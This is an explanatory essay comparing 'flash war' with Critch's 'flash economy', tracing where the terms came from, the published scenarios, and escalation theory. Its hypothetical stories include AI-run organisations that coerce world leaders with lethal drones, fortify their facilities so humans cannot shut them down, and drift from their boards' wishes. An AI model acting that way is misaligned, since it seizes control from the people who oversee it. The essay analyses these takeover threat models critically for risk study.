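# Flash war and its comparison with the flash economy

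## What "flash war" and "flash economy" mean

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems on rival sides start or escalate faster than human commanders can intervene. A flash economy is an economy of automated organisations that forms and grows within months, before people can act together to steer it. Both are hypothetical. The idea of a flash war is older, and far more people have written about it.

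Suppose two countries are in a standoff at sea, and each has sent a swarm of armed drones to patrol the same strait. One swarm's software classifies sunlight glinting off the water as a rocket flame, and the swarm fires at once because it may be destroyed if it waits even a few seconds. The other swarm detects the incoming missiles and fires back while the duty officers in both headquarters are still reading the first alert.

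In *Speed Kills* (2016), physicist Jürgen Altmann and international relations scholar Frank Sauer described a clash of this kind, including the sun glint. They argued that nobody could train for, test or foresee the interaction between two such swarms.

Whether events move too fast depends on who has to intervene. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, estimate that communication with a remote weapon is delayed by up to a few seconds and that people need a few minutes to think. Cold War officers usually had that long. A ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours, which left time to check whether a warning was false. Two swarms at close range would leave only seconds. In a flash economy, legislators, regulators and judges would have to react, and a few months may be as short for them as seconds are for an officer.

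### Where the term "flash war" came from

The name comes from "flash crash", a finance term for a sudden, deep and mostly short-lived fall in market prices in which automated trading plays a large part. In the best-known flash crash, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell nearly 10 percent within minutes.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, did much to popularize the term "flash war." It is the title of one part of his 2018 book, *Army of None*. His Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second*, published the same year, compared flash wars with flash crashes for a wider audience.

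He was not the first to use it, though. The phrase was in print by 12 April 2015, when Alexander Velez-Green wrote in Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) that instead of a flash crash, autonomous weapons "could start a 'flash war.'" One of his examples, a price war between two booksellers on Amazon, is still the easiest way to see what a feedback loop between automated systems is. One seller's program always set its price at 1.27059 times the rival's price for the same textbook on fly genetics. The other seller's program always set its own at 0.9983 times the first. Multiply the two numbers and each full round raises both prices by about 27 percent. At that rate a $50 book passes $23 million after some 55 rounds, and in April 2011 the price did in fact top $23.6 million. Each rule looks harmless on its own; the runaway price comes from the pair. (It also took weeks, and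 one of the sellers eventually noticed and stepped in, so there was nothing "flash" about it.)

The timing of UN meetings on autonomous weapons explains much of how the idea spread. Velez-Green addressed his essay to the government delegates meeting in Geneva in April 2015 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Altmann and Sauer published their post on 8 April 2016, three days before the next such meeting. On the day that meeting opened, Scharre gave a talk entitled "Flash war" at a Geneva side event on *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Altmann and Sauer also drew on finance. Their post mentioned only the stock market in general, as a warning that algorithms can interact in ways nobody foresees, while their longer 2017 article discussed the 2010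 crash itself. Neither piece used the words "flash war", so the argument and the name have somewhat different origins.

Later writers have applied the name to two different sequences of events. In the first, machines on both sides keep reacting to each other and the violence escalates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a case in which an error in one country's automated defences sets off attacks and counter-attacks too quick for anyone to stop. In the second, a false alarm triggers a standing order to retaliate with everything, which leaves no room for escalation. The comparison with a flash crash fits the first sequence much better, since a crash also results from many programs reacting to each other. The second is closer to the Cold War fear of accidental nuclear war. The definition above covers both, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

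A flash war also does not require robots that choose their own targets. Walker and Wiley (2018), two US officers, wrote a fictional scenario in which the United States and China reach a limited nuclear exchange in less than two hours, even though neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

### Where the flash economy came from

The term "flash economy" comes from AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors and no single one is in charge. In Critch's flash economy, automated organisations make deals with companies and each other so quickly that within months they control much of production and people can no longer stop them. Nobody organises against them in time, largely because almost everyone welcomes the cheap goods.

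Drift is the gradual movement of an automated economy away from human interests through many individually welcome deals. Unlike a war, it involves no single alarming event. Drift is gradual in the sense that each step is small, but the steps can follow one another quickly, and a flash economy drifts within months.

Critch's essay discusses "Flash wars" and "Flash economies" in adjacent sections of its half on fast stories. He links them through the robust agent-agnostic process, his term for a process, such as an arms race, that continues whichever actors carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person soon rejoins them, and it hardly matters who is in front. The process behind his flash war is the practice of deterring big threats with big threats, and the one behind his flash economy is competitive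 pressure to produce. On this view, repairing or replacing one machine or company may leave the process running as before.

He takes no position on exactly how quickly an economy like this could form, and he also describes slower versions in which it takes years. He credits the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander with an earlier name for a self-contained network of companies that runs without people, the "ascended economy", so what is new in the flash economy is mostly the claim about pace.

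### The military systems involved

Most writers have in mind weapons that select and engage targets. Once switched on, such a weapon finds and attacks targets without further human input, a description close to the wording of a 2012 Pentagon directive. The usual example is the Kargu-2, a small attack drone. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) quotes a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya, in which drones and weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating forces, and infers only that autonomous weapons may have seen combat for the first time. That caution seems right, because the UN sentence lists unmanned combat aircraft and autonomous weapons together, joined by "or", and so does not establish that a machine picked the targets.

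The boundary of this category is not sharp. Ships and bases have long had defensive guns and missiles that can shoot down incoming rockets without a human decision, because people can't react in time. Altmann and Sauer call these systems automatic, since they repeat set actions against objects in a fairly predictable setting, and they reserve "autonomous" for weapons that would roam open ground for long periods. They concede that some existing systems fall in between, such as those that fire back at the source of an attack. The number of autonomous weapons may soon matter as much as how they are defined. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the US Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones by 2025.

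Cyber systems attack or defend computer networks. Active cyber defence is the example relevant to flash war. A network's own software may trace an intruder and strike back at the intruder's machines, which is called hacking back. Defense One reported in 2015 that governments and companies around the world were investing in active defences. At the time, hacking back was difficult but technically feasible, and it was not US policy. Attacks on networks move so quickly that both attacker and defender have to automate, and two countries with such defences could set each other off much as the booksellers' programs did.

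A decision aid assesses a situation or recommends actions to a commander without taking the action itself. Missile early-warning networks are the oldest kind, and software designed to predict conflicts or plan strategy is a newer one. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) distinguishes automated systems in the theatre of war, such as border-patrol machines that begin shooting at each other by mistake, from systems far from it, such as a planning tool that wrongly warns of an imminent attack. The planning tool's errors can be worse because they reach the people who decide whether to go to war.

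### Human in, on or out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and the phrase describes where a person stands in it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the standard definitions:

- With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person to approve the next step.
- With a human on the loop, the machine carries on by itself while a person watches and can halt it.
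- With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise the machine or step in while it works. A thermostat in an empty house is Scharre's homely case: the owner learns how it behaved only on coming home.

The middle position, with a human on the loop, can suggest more control than the supervisor has. The supervisor can in principle stop the machine at any moment, but in practice the correction comes some time after the failure, because signals take time to travel and people take time to realize that something is wrong. The harm the machine can do before then depends on how dangerous its task is and how fast it works. Scharre compares the people who oversee high-speed trading to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on the highway, who has a steering wheel but is in practice a passenger. A military could truthfully report that its weapons have a human on the loop and still be unable to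 stop a clash that lasts twenty seconds.

A person in the loop is a stronger safeguard, but only if that person exercises their own judgment. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a friendly Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its crew trusted the system and shot the aircraft down. Some people resist the bias. In 1983 a computer warned the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov that five American missiles were on their way. He decided that a real attack would not consist of five missiles and correctly reported a malfunction.

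### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when someone intends it, as when a government that is losing a conventional war uses a nuclear weapon to halt its enemy. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that faster machines could make this more likely, since leaders who fear a quick defeat have less time to look for alternatives. Escalation is inadvertent when someone acts intentionally without realizing that the act will escalate the conflict. For example, a country might destroy a radar station to clear a path for its bombers, unaware that its rival relies on it for warning of a nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when the act itself is unintended, as when the border-patrol machines open fire on each other by mistake.

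A flash war would not fit neatly into these categories. In the strait, the first shot is an accident. The second swarm's return fire is not accidental, because the swarm did what its designers meant it to do under attack, but no commander on that side chose at that moment to widen the conflict. Much of the human intention in a flash war would date from months or years earlier, when someone wrote the rules of engagement into software.

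Whether a false alarm spreads also depends on the crisis around it. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Scharre gives almost the same definition in a 2017 UN collection that also contains *Autonomous weapon systems under international humanitarian law*. In his example, the major powers rebuilt their nuclear forces so that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack, which made such an attack less tempting. The two swarms lack this stability. Whichever fires first may destroy the other within seconds, so each side has reason to set its software to fire on weak evidence. Faster machines do not necessarily add to this pressure, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* acknowledges that autonomous systems might sometimes give leaders more time.

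### Hotlines, confidence-building measures and circuit breakers

Governments and market regulators already have tools for slowing a crisis. A hotline is a standing, tested communication link between rival governments or militaries for use in a crisis, like the one Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A confidence-building measure is an agreed step, such as an inspection, a rule of conduct or advance notice of a large military exercise, that makes rivals' actions easier to understand and accidents less likely to escalate. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity, such as a share price, moves too far too fast. It works on a stock exchange because an authority above the traders can impose it on all of them at once.

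## The published stories, step by step

"Flash War, v.1" is a story of a few sentences in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Country A builds AI to monitor foreign arsenals, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons, and Country B does the same. Each country hopes its monitoring will deter the other from attacking. Critch then gives two versions of the ending.

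In v.1a, humans are out of the loop. Each country configures its detection system to respond to any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and the enemy's allies. One day Country A's system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone.

In v.1b, humans are in the loop. Each country appoints one or more people to watch the system's output and publicly instructs them to retaliate just as completely if they perceive an attack. Country A's system malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams, and again everyone dies.

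It matters that the instruction is public. A threat deters only a rival who has heard it and believes it, and it is easier to believe if the officers on duty have no discretion. The logic of the threat therefore pushes the people in v.1b towards behaving like the machine in v.1a. They may still not behave that way. Petrov did not in 1983, although protocol called for treating the warning as a real attack. So v.1b is a less certain route to war, and arguably not a flash war at all, because a person does get to decide. (Critch doesn't say how long the team has.)

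### Why Critch points to deterrence

Critch accepts that both versions could count as accidents, and that less error-prone detection would make them less likely. But he puts more emphasis on the practice of deterring threats with threats, which he calls an essential part of the cause.

The malfunction is also common to both versions, but the standing order is probably the better candidate for the root cause, because without it a false alarm would lead only to an embarrassing report. As long as a standing order depends on an imperfect alarm, war will eventually follow, and better engineering mostly delays it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a false alarm getting past every check is 1 percent a year. The chance of at least one in 50 years is then about 39 percent. Halving the yearly chance lowers the 50-year figure to about 22 percent, which is a substantial improvement but still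 far from safe.

Critch also borrows the term "structural risk" from AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe for a danger that lies in the relationship between the parties. In this story, the parties deeply distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch lists deterrence by threat as one example of a robust agent-agnostic process, which resumes after interference and continues regardless of who performs its steps. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, described it slightly differently in a comment posted as tkgilbert. He said that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. To understand a market of this kind, you would ask whether it has monopolies, unions and captured regulators before asking what any one company intends.

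Critch suspects that some control loop keeps any such process going. In an economy the loop is competition, which rewards faster producers and eliminates slower ones, whichever firms they are. He does not describe a loop for war, but presumably it is fear, because a government that withdraws its threat feels exposed and soon restores it.

He shows that a process is agent-agnostic by retelling a story with different agents in the roles. The flash economy has three slower versions. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another they start with the engineers. In the third, banks also automate to keep up with the companies' deals, and regulators demand more detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and the rest either follow or lose influence. All three stories end with machines producing for each other while people lack enough food, water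 or air.

This is suggestive, but Critch held the ending fixed while he changed the middle, so the retellings illustrate the idea without testing it. One commenter asked for an essay on a single process of this kind, with evidence that it exists, which seems like the right request.

The concept is most useful for deciding where to intervene. You can work on the agents, by trying to give every company or weapon a strong preference against harming people, or on the process, by trying to reduce the competitive pressure. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary. In his example of the group walking to a restaurant, he adds that if you want one person not to go, it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group than that person alone. By analogy, a mutual limit on automatic retaliation might be easier to get than restraint by one government alone. Some of these processes may also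 be good. Critch endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition in regulation, which might keep pace with technology in a way that legislatures can't.

### How retaliation might become automatic

Critch's story opens after its two countries have already adopted their policies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* contains a longer story about how militaries might reach that point.

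Officials begin by giving AI systems intelligence about their opponents and asking for the most promising plan. The systems reliably plan better than humans, so they gain influence. Then a new technology makes attacks faster and stealthier. Military leaders fear a surprise attack that would cripple them before they could respond, so they reluctantly hand more and more control of retaliation to AI. They know that a malfunction could start a war. They would prefer that every country automate less, but they don't trust their rivals to hold back, and all sides gradually remove the human from the loop.

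A single system wrongly detects an attack and strikes back. The other side's systems retaliate automatically, and further waves of attacks follow. The people in charge struggle to find the cause because they can't see how the software reaches its decisions. The war is over before they understand how it began.

The same work illustrates the leaders' dilemma with hypothetical figures. Leaders might accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction if they thought the alternative was a 99 percent chance of losing a war. The argument depends mostly on the 99 percent, because a government that expected only a modest disadvantage from keeping its officers in charge would have much less reason to take that risk.

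### Red lines in drone fleets

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a war story that needs no malfunction. ("Omnicide" means the killing of all or almost all humans. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto.)

The story starts with robots and cheap solar power making countries less dependent on trade. Each country comes to see the others as expendable, expects them to see it the same way, and prepares for war. Governments promote fighting with drones because it is cheaper and fewer soldiers die. At first, human operators control the drones remotely. AI systems then become so much better at coordinating large groups that almost all control passes to them, and fleets of tens of millions of drones can move in sync.

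Next, as national leaders negotiate, they sometimes try to look tough by tightening their defence policies and writing them directly into the drones' software as red lines. If another state crosses a line, the fleet attacks at once. The policies are narrow at first, but the counterattacks are excessive, so each one crosses a deeper red line on the other side.

The two authors give no worked example, but one is easy to construct. One country's drones destroy any aircraft that comes within five kilometres of the border, along with the site that launched it. That site is on the neighbour's soil, and the neighbour's drones answer any strike there by destroying the airbase responsible. Losing an airbase triggers the first country's rule for attacking command centres. Every drone has followed its government's instructions. If the responses were smaller, the chain would end, because one of them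 would eventually be too small to trigger the next.

Leaders who want to reverse the process find it difficult, and their constituents see the attempt as weakness. More automated conflicts break out. The machines keep fighting even as people in some countries die out, and eventually the war spreads across the world and kills almost everyone.

The story leaves unclear how the first red line is crossed. If leaders tighten their red lines to show strength, their rivals presumably know where the lines are and have good reason not to cross them. A stray drone would explain the first crossing, as would a line that two governments interpret differently.

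Each attack in the drone story is quick, but the war lasts long enough for the leaders to regret it and worry about their standing at home. In his 2021 essay, Critch sketched a "slow war" in which both sides reluctantly keep building deadlier robots until nobody is left, and he observed that slow wars give peacemakers more chances. The leaders in the drone story pass up these chances because they would lose support by taking them.

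*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, points out that human pilots still fly most of the drones in the Russia–Ukraine war remotely. It distinguishes autonomy in navigation and in the final approach to a target from autonomous decisions to select and engage targets, which coded red lines would require. The paper predicts that development of pilotless combat aircraft will continue and that governing them will be harder than governing today's drones. Observers can see drones and detect the factories that make them, but whether a drone waits for its pilot or fires on a coded rule depends on its software.

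### Three plots that share a name

These stories, together with Scharre's, amount to three different plots, and they go wrong in different places.

In the false-alarm plot, as in Flash War v.1a, one component gives wrong information about the world and the response is fixed in advance. Engineers can improve the component, and governments can soften the response.

In Scharre's story, machines interact in a way that nobody foresaw, and this can happen without any faulty component. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described rivals who have to go faster to keep up with each other, until their interactions escalate in ways that people struggle to control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the same kind of feedback loop and adds that a market crash only affects money. War also has less to stop such a loop, because battlefields have no circuit breakers, as Scharre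 noted in *Foreign Policy*. Better sensors would help little, and each military can test only its own half of the interaction.

In the red-line plot, the machines follow rules that politicians chose, and no mistake is involved. Anyone who could read both sides' rules could work out beforehand where a chain of responses would lead. The outcome is still hard to prevent, because no one person is likely to see both sets of rules and because loosening a rule looks weak.

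The story in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is a hybrid, since it opens with a false alarm and continues with machines reacting to each other. The distinction matters most for judging evidence. A record of false alarms bears directly on the first plot, and a flash crash resembles Scharre's. Neither is much evidence of how governments would behave once they had written a public threat into software.

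### The flash economy, with dates

Critch's fast economic story is "The Production Web, v.1d". On day 1, a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin. To encourage people to use it, CoinMart gives away software that bargains automatically in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on code instead of managers. Each DAO searches the web for profitable business relationships and brokers them by email. It takes its cut through a smart contract, a program that pays out automatically when certain conditions hold. Five DAOs are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

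Better bargaining earns more GasCoin, so most DAOs soon make deals with human companies for computing power to improve their methods. By day 90, many DAOs can model human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably and can infer private information. One sets up anonymous news sites. Between days 90 and 100, such sites start to leak true information about existing companies, which subtly shifts the companies' positions and makes them more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company, and customers get many free goods and services.

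Within the first six months, DAOs also make deals with mining, construction and robotics companies to build large, well-defended facilities. Many people don't notice how much of the economy now runs through DAOs, but well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers do.

During months 6 to 12, one especially rich DAO buys control of major real estate companies and starts building free solar-powered homes. It hires roughly 100,000 carpenters and builds 10,000 houses a day, rising to 100,000 a day by the end of the year as robots take over. Housing prices fall, and many homeowners receive free cars, yachts or new houses so that they won't press for regulation. Some religious leaders call it all a miracle. Some officials worry, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs seem beneficial.

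Year two opens with the news that every nuclear-armed country has agreed to give up its nuclear weapons in a deal arranged by a DAO. Lethal drones were sent to some of the leaders to pressure them into agreeing, and the public celebrates the deal. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and builds five more a day until its resources run out.

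Taken literally, that rate would turn one factory into about 60 million in ten days if none shut down, or one for every 2.5 square kilometres of land on Earth. In Critch's story, these events take months, so many of the factories must exhaust their resources quickly, and it would be a mistake to read his rates as forecasts.

The three DAOs divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own in case of a future war with the others. By the time people are collectively certain that something is wrong, they depend on the DAOs' facilities for basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run short, until people can no longer survive.

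Drift describes the first year of this story well but the second year less well, since a visit from a lethal drone is a threat rather than a welcome deal. The threat causes no outcry because the public likes the result.

### War and economy compared

| | Flash War v.1a | Drone red lines | Production Web v.1d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A false attack warning | A state crosses a coded line | A company releases free bargaining software |
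| Driving pressure | Deterring threats with threats | The same, plus leaders' wish to look tough | Competition to produce and trade |
| Pace | Unstated, but retaliation is automatic | Fast attacks within a longer war | Most major companies involved in five months; factories spreading in year two |
| Who notices | Everyone, too late | Everyone, including leaders who want to stop | At first, executives and some agencies |
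| Who benefits on the way | Both sides, while deterrence holds | Leaders who look strong; soldiers whom drones replace | Almost everyone |
| Reversibility | None once retaliation begins | Possible, but difficult and politically costly | Possible early on; not once the facilities are defended and essential |

The stories differ most in who notices and who benefits. In v.1a, people would know at once that something terrible was happening but could do nothing about it. In v.1d, they have months to act, but most see no reason to. This difference also affects whether a hotline would help, since someone has to want to use it.

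The drone war falls between the two. Its leaders can see the harm and have some time to act, so ignorance and speed don't fully explain why they fail. It is more like the economy story than a reader might expect from its weapons, because in both stories people would lose something by stopping first.

Critch and Tsimerman class the drone war as intentional killing and a newer economic story of their own as unintentional killing. In the economic story, robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and soon become the main producers and consumers. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines displace crops because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects.

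The drone war counts as intentional under the legal doctrine of transferred intent, by which someone who sets out to murder one person and kills a crowd has murdered the crowd. The governments' policies are meant to kill some people, and nearly everyone dies. By the same rule, Flash War v.1a would presumably be intentional too, because each country has ordered its enemy's annihilation, even though a student of escalation would call the trigger accidental. The distinction is not entirely clear in the economic case either, because machines in the "unintentional" story kill violent human protesters as pests.

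The economy stories can lead to armed conflict. Version 1d ends with three automated organisations fortifying against each other, which is roughly where a flash war begins. In another story from Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, a robotics company destroys foreign spy drones over its facilities and launches an unauthorised counterattack abroad. Its own government sends in the police, the company responds with a covert cyberattack, and the government answers with military force. Other robotics companies see this as a terrifying precedent, and civil wars break out in many countries at once.

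### Why would aligned companies harm their owners?

The main objection to the economy story appeared in the comments under Critch's essay. Critch wrote that each automated company's objective is roughly to maximise production. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked why any company would have that goal if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. An AI system is aligned to the extent that it does what the people it works for want. Christiano argued that an aligned company would also automate fully, join the network of trades and grow about as fast as its rivals, then use the proceeds for its owners, who need to eat and breathe. He asked at what point it would start to use its resources against them. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, likewise thought that the failures came from ordinary misalignment in individual systems.

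One possible answer is that companies that spend anything on people lose out to those that reinvest everything. Christiano thinks this effect is very weak. He estimated that if the average saving rate is 99 percent and yours is 95 percent, your share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is nearer a third, which supports his view.) Your wealth would still have grown several thousandfold, so keeping people alive and comfortable would cost very little.

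Critch replied with a story about a board of directors and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly, which keeps the software's decisions close to what the board wants but slows the company down. The board tells the software to act alone more and more often, overruling its warning that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Each company's board approves every step towards a result that nobody chose. The boards would all like each other to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law gets in the way.

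His reply depends on alignment being a matter of degree, so that small shortfalls can accumulate. His example was that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 multiplied by itself any number of times is still 1. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to alignment only if errors compound and nobody corrects them along the way.

Christiano was not persuaded, because he considered software that keeps the board happy from day to day while moving further from what it really wants a textbook case of misalignment. By this point he and Critch largely agreed about what happens in the boardroom but disagreed about the remedy. Christiano would make the software more trustworthy, and Critch would help the boards reach an agreement. Another commenter suggested that much depends on how much effort the meetings take. If a small team can do the job in a couple of days,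 the system is only slightly misaligned and Critch's description is apt. If the job takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

The objection is strongest against the slower stories, in which ordinary companies have ordinary shareholders. In v.1d, it is less clear whom a DAO is supposed to serve, and the harder question is why governments would let such organisations acquire so much. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, argued in the same thread that a handful of powers could force a slowdown, and that aligned AI advisers would warn their leaders in time. Critch was less confident, and estimated a chance of 10 percent or more that competing cultures will gradually give up control of their technology until it causes human extinction this century.

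The objection in its original form does not carry over to war. The system in Flash War v.1a does what its government configured it to do, on the basis of a false warning, and the harm to its own side comes largely from the enemy. For war, the objection has to be that a well-aligned AI would advise its government not to adopt such a policy.

Shulman made that claim when a commenter proposed a new version of Flash War. In the commenter's version, governments delegate military decisions to AI systems that mean well but are less competent than everyone supposes. The systems recommend hair-trigger commitments, and the war then moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman found such complete and irreversible delegation implausible. He argued that an AI capable enough to launch nuclear weapons without direction from human leaders should also be good at forecasting the risk. The commenter answered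 that leaders might wrongly assume that a system that performed well in many other fields was equally good at this one. They might also be unwilling to take back control in the middle of a war, for fear of falling behind.

Shulman's argument seems strong for advanced AI and weak for simple automation. An alarm wired to a launcher can start the war in v.1a, but it can't advise anyone. A good adviser might not prevent the drone war either, because its leaders already want to back down but don't because of the practical difficulty and how it would look.

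### How much a story can establish

Critch and Tsimerman say they wrote their stories mainly to answer the question "But how?", which keeps coming up in AI policy debates. A story can answer it by showing that a series of steps fits together. It also exposes the assumptions each step needs, which gives critics something specific to challenge. One reviewer of Critch's essay praised its stories as "somewhat minimal proofs of concept" but doubted some of those assumptions.

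A story can't show that its ending is likely. If it has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance of happening. Extra detail lowers that chance, even though it usually makes a story more convincing. Critch has a partial defence, because he claims that the ending doesn't depend on any one sequence, and that if companies don't automate managers first, they will automate engineers first. The chances of the different routes would then add up.

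But the routes are not independent. The same reviewer pointed out that almost all of the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a product. If the assumption is wrong, it weakens most of the economic stories at once. The war stories also share a weak point, since all of them except v.1b require governments to let machines retaliate without asking for approval.

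## Theory of when fast automated responses escalate

A rapid exchange of fire between two automated forces escalates only if the replies tend to be stronger than the attacks that provoked them. The escalation becomes a flash war if nobody can intervene soon enough. Most of the theory is about why militaries would end up with machines that respond this way.

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a 2019 talk in which Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, examined how two traits of autonomous weapons could affect arms races and escalation. The weapons may operate faster, and people may have less control over them. These traits often go together but don't have to. For example, Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that President Putin announced in 2018, would take more than a day and a half to reach New York from the Denmark Strait. Horowitz,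 Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that if nobody can recall it, two governments could be negotiating peace while the torpedo was still on its way.

### The race to react faster

A drone that waits for its operator's command is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, because the signal takes time to travel and an enemy can jam it. Altmann and Sauer consider the time saved even more important than the protection from jamming. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would have to decide how to compete.

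Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed". In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, he said he expects the change to take decades and to start from the automatic defences already on warships. He describes this narrow zone of machine control spreading until it covers a whole front, with thousands of drones on each side. Commanders could still adjust the general plan, like a coach on the sidelines, but they couldn't intervene in each exchange.

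A footnote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* explains that this race could leave everyone worse off, because faster reactions may be useful when only one side has them but harmful when both do. The first country to automate gains time, because its machines finish in seconds what used to take minutes. When its rival catches up, that gain disappears and each country faces a faster opponent than before. Catching up may not take long, since autonomy is mostly software, which is easy to copy and, as Altmann and Sauer note, vulnerable to theft.

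The argument depends on the claim that speed wins battles. Scharre himself said in the interview that finding the best way to use a new technology matters more than getting it first. The pressure is probably greatest where most of the time goes to deciding, as in cyberattacks or a clash between swarms at close range. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, deciding in one second instead of sixty gains much less.

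### Fear of losing forces to a first strike

The fear that forces will not survive if they hold their fire is older than autonomous weapons. During the Cold War, both superpowers put several separately aimed warheads on a single missile, so that one missile could destroy several of the enemy's on the ground. That made striking first more attractive and increased the pressure to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land.

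Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms bring this problem back through close-range standoffs, as in the strait, and by making it more tempting to plan a surprise attack. An attacker with swarms risks few of its own soldiers, pays little for each drone and can strike from many directions at once. (The Pentagon flew a swarm of 103 micro-drones in a 2016 demonstration.) Altmann and Sauer expect the combination of low cost and low casualties to favour whoever attacks first, though neither would change much alone.

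Small drones could also attack the antennas, sensors or air intakes that nuclear forces depend on. An attacker might have little confidence of disarming its enemy this way, but the enemy would still have more reason to be nervous because someone could try.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns that if conventional war speeds up enough, a government may worry that it will lose before it realises it is losing. It might respond by putting its nuclear forces on higher alert, automating more of the launch process or giving field commanders advance permission to fire. These measures are meant to deter an attack, but each leaves fewer steps between an accident and a nuclear launch.

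Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons. A country that uses swarms against an opponent without any may do terrible damage, but the opponent would have no machines to respond automatically and continue the escalation.

### Rules that nobody can test against the rival

Altmann and Sauer argued that nobody can test a clash between two rival swarms beforehand, because each side keeps its real software secret and may change it at short notice. EFF, a US digital-rights group, took a similar view in 2018, calling the interactions between opposing nations' systems impossible to model and central to the greatest risk from military AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons perform unreliably in unfamiliar environments, and a first encounter with a rival's live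 software would be unfamiliar.

Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough period. A system is tightly coupled when one failure triggers the next with too little slack for anyone to intervene.

His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve closed, which blocked the emergency water supply, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed the mistake. A pressure valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody was attacking the plant,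 whereas in a war the enemy would be looking for combinations of failures like this.

Automation also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose a thousand human operators each misjudge a certain radar echo one time in a thousand. Whenever the echo appears, about one of them will fire by mistake. A thousand drones with identical software would nearly always get it right, but one time in a thousand they might all fire together. The average number of mistaken shots is the same, but only the drones' error would look like an all-out attack. Scharre considers this a key difference between autonomous weapons and those that need human approval, since people rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

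The theory can't predict how often such accidents will happen, as Scharre acknowledges. It also doesn't show that surprising interactions will be violent. Two swarms that have never encountered each other might confuse each other and do nothing. Unpredictability becomes dangerous mainly when the swarms' owners have already set them to fire early and heavily.

### Automation bias under time pressure

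Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that haste makes people in the loop less likely to disagree with the machine. It pushes them away from slower reasoning and towards the quick, intuitive judgment that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task did worse than those without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its bad advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

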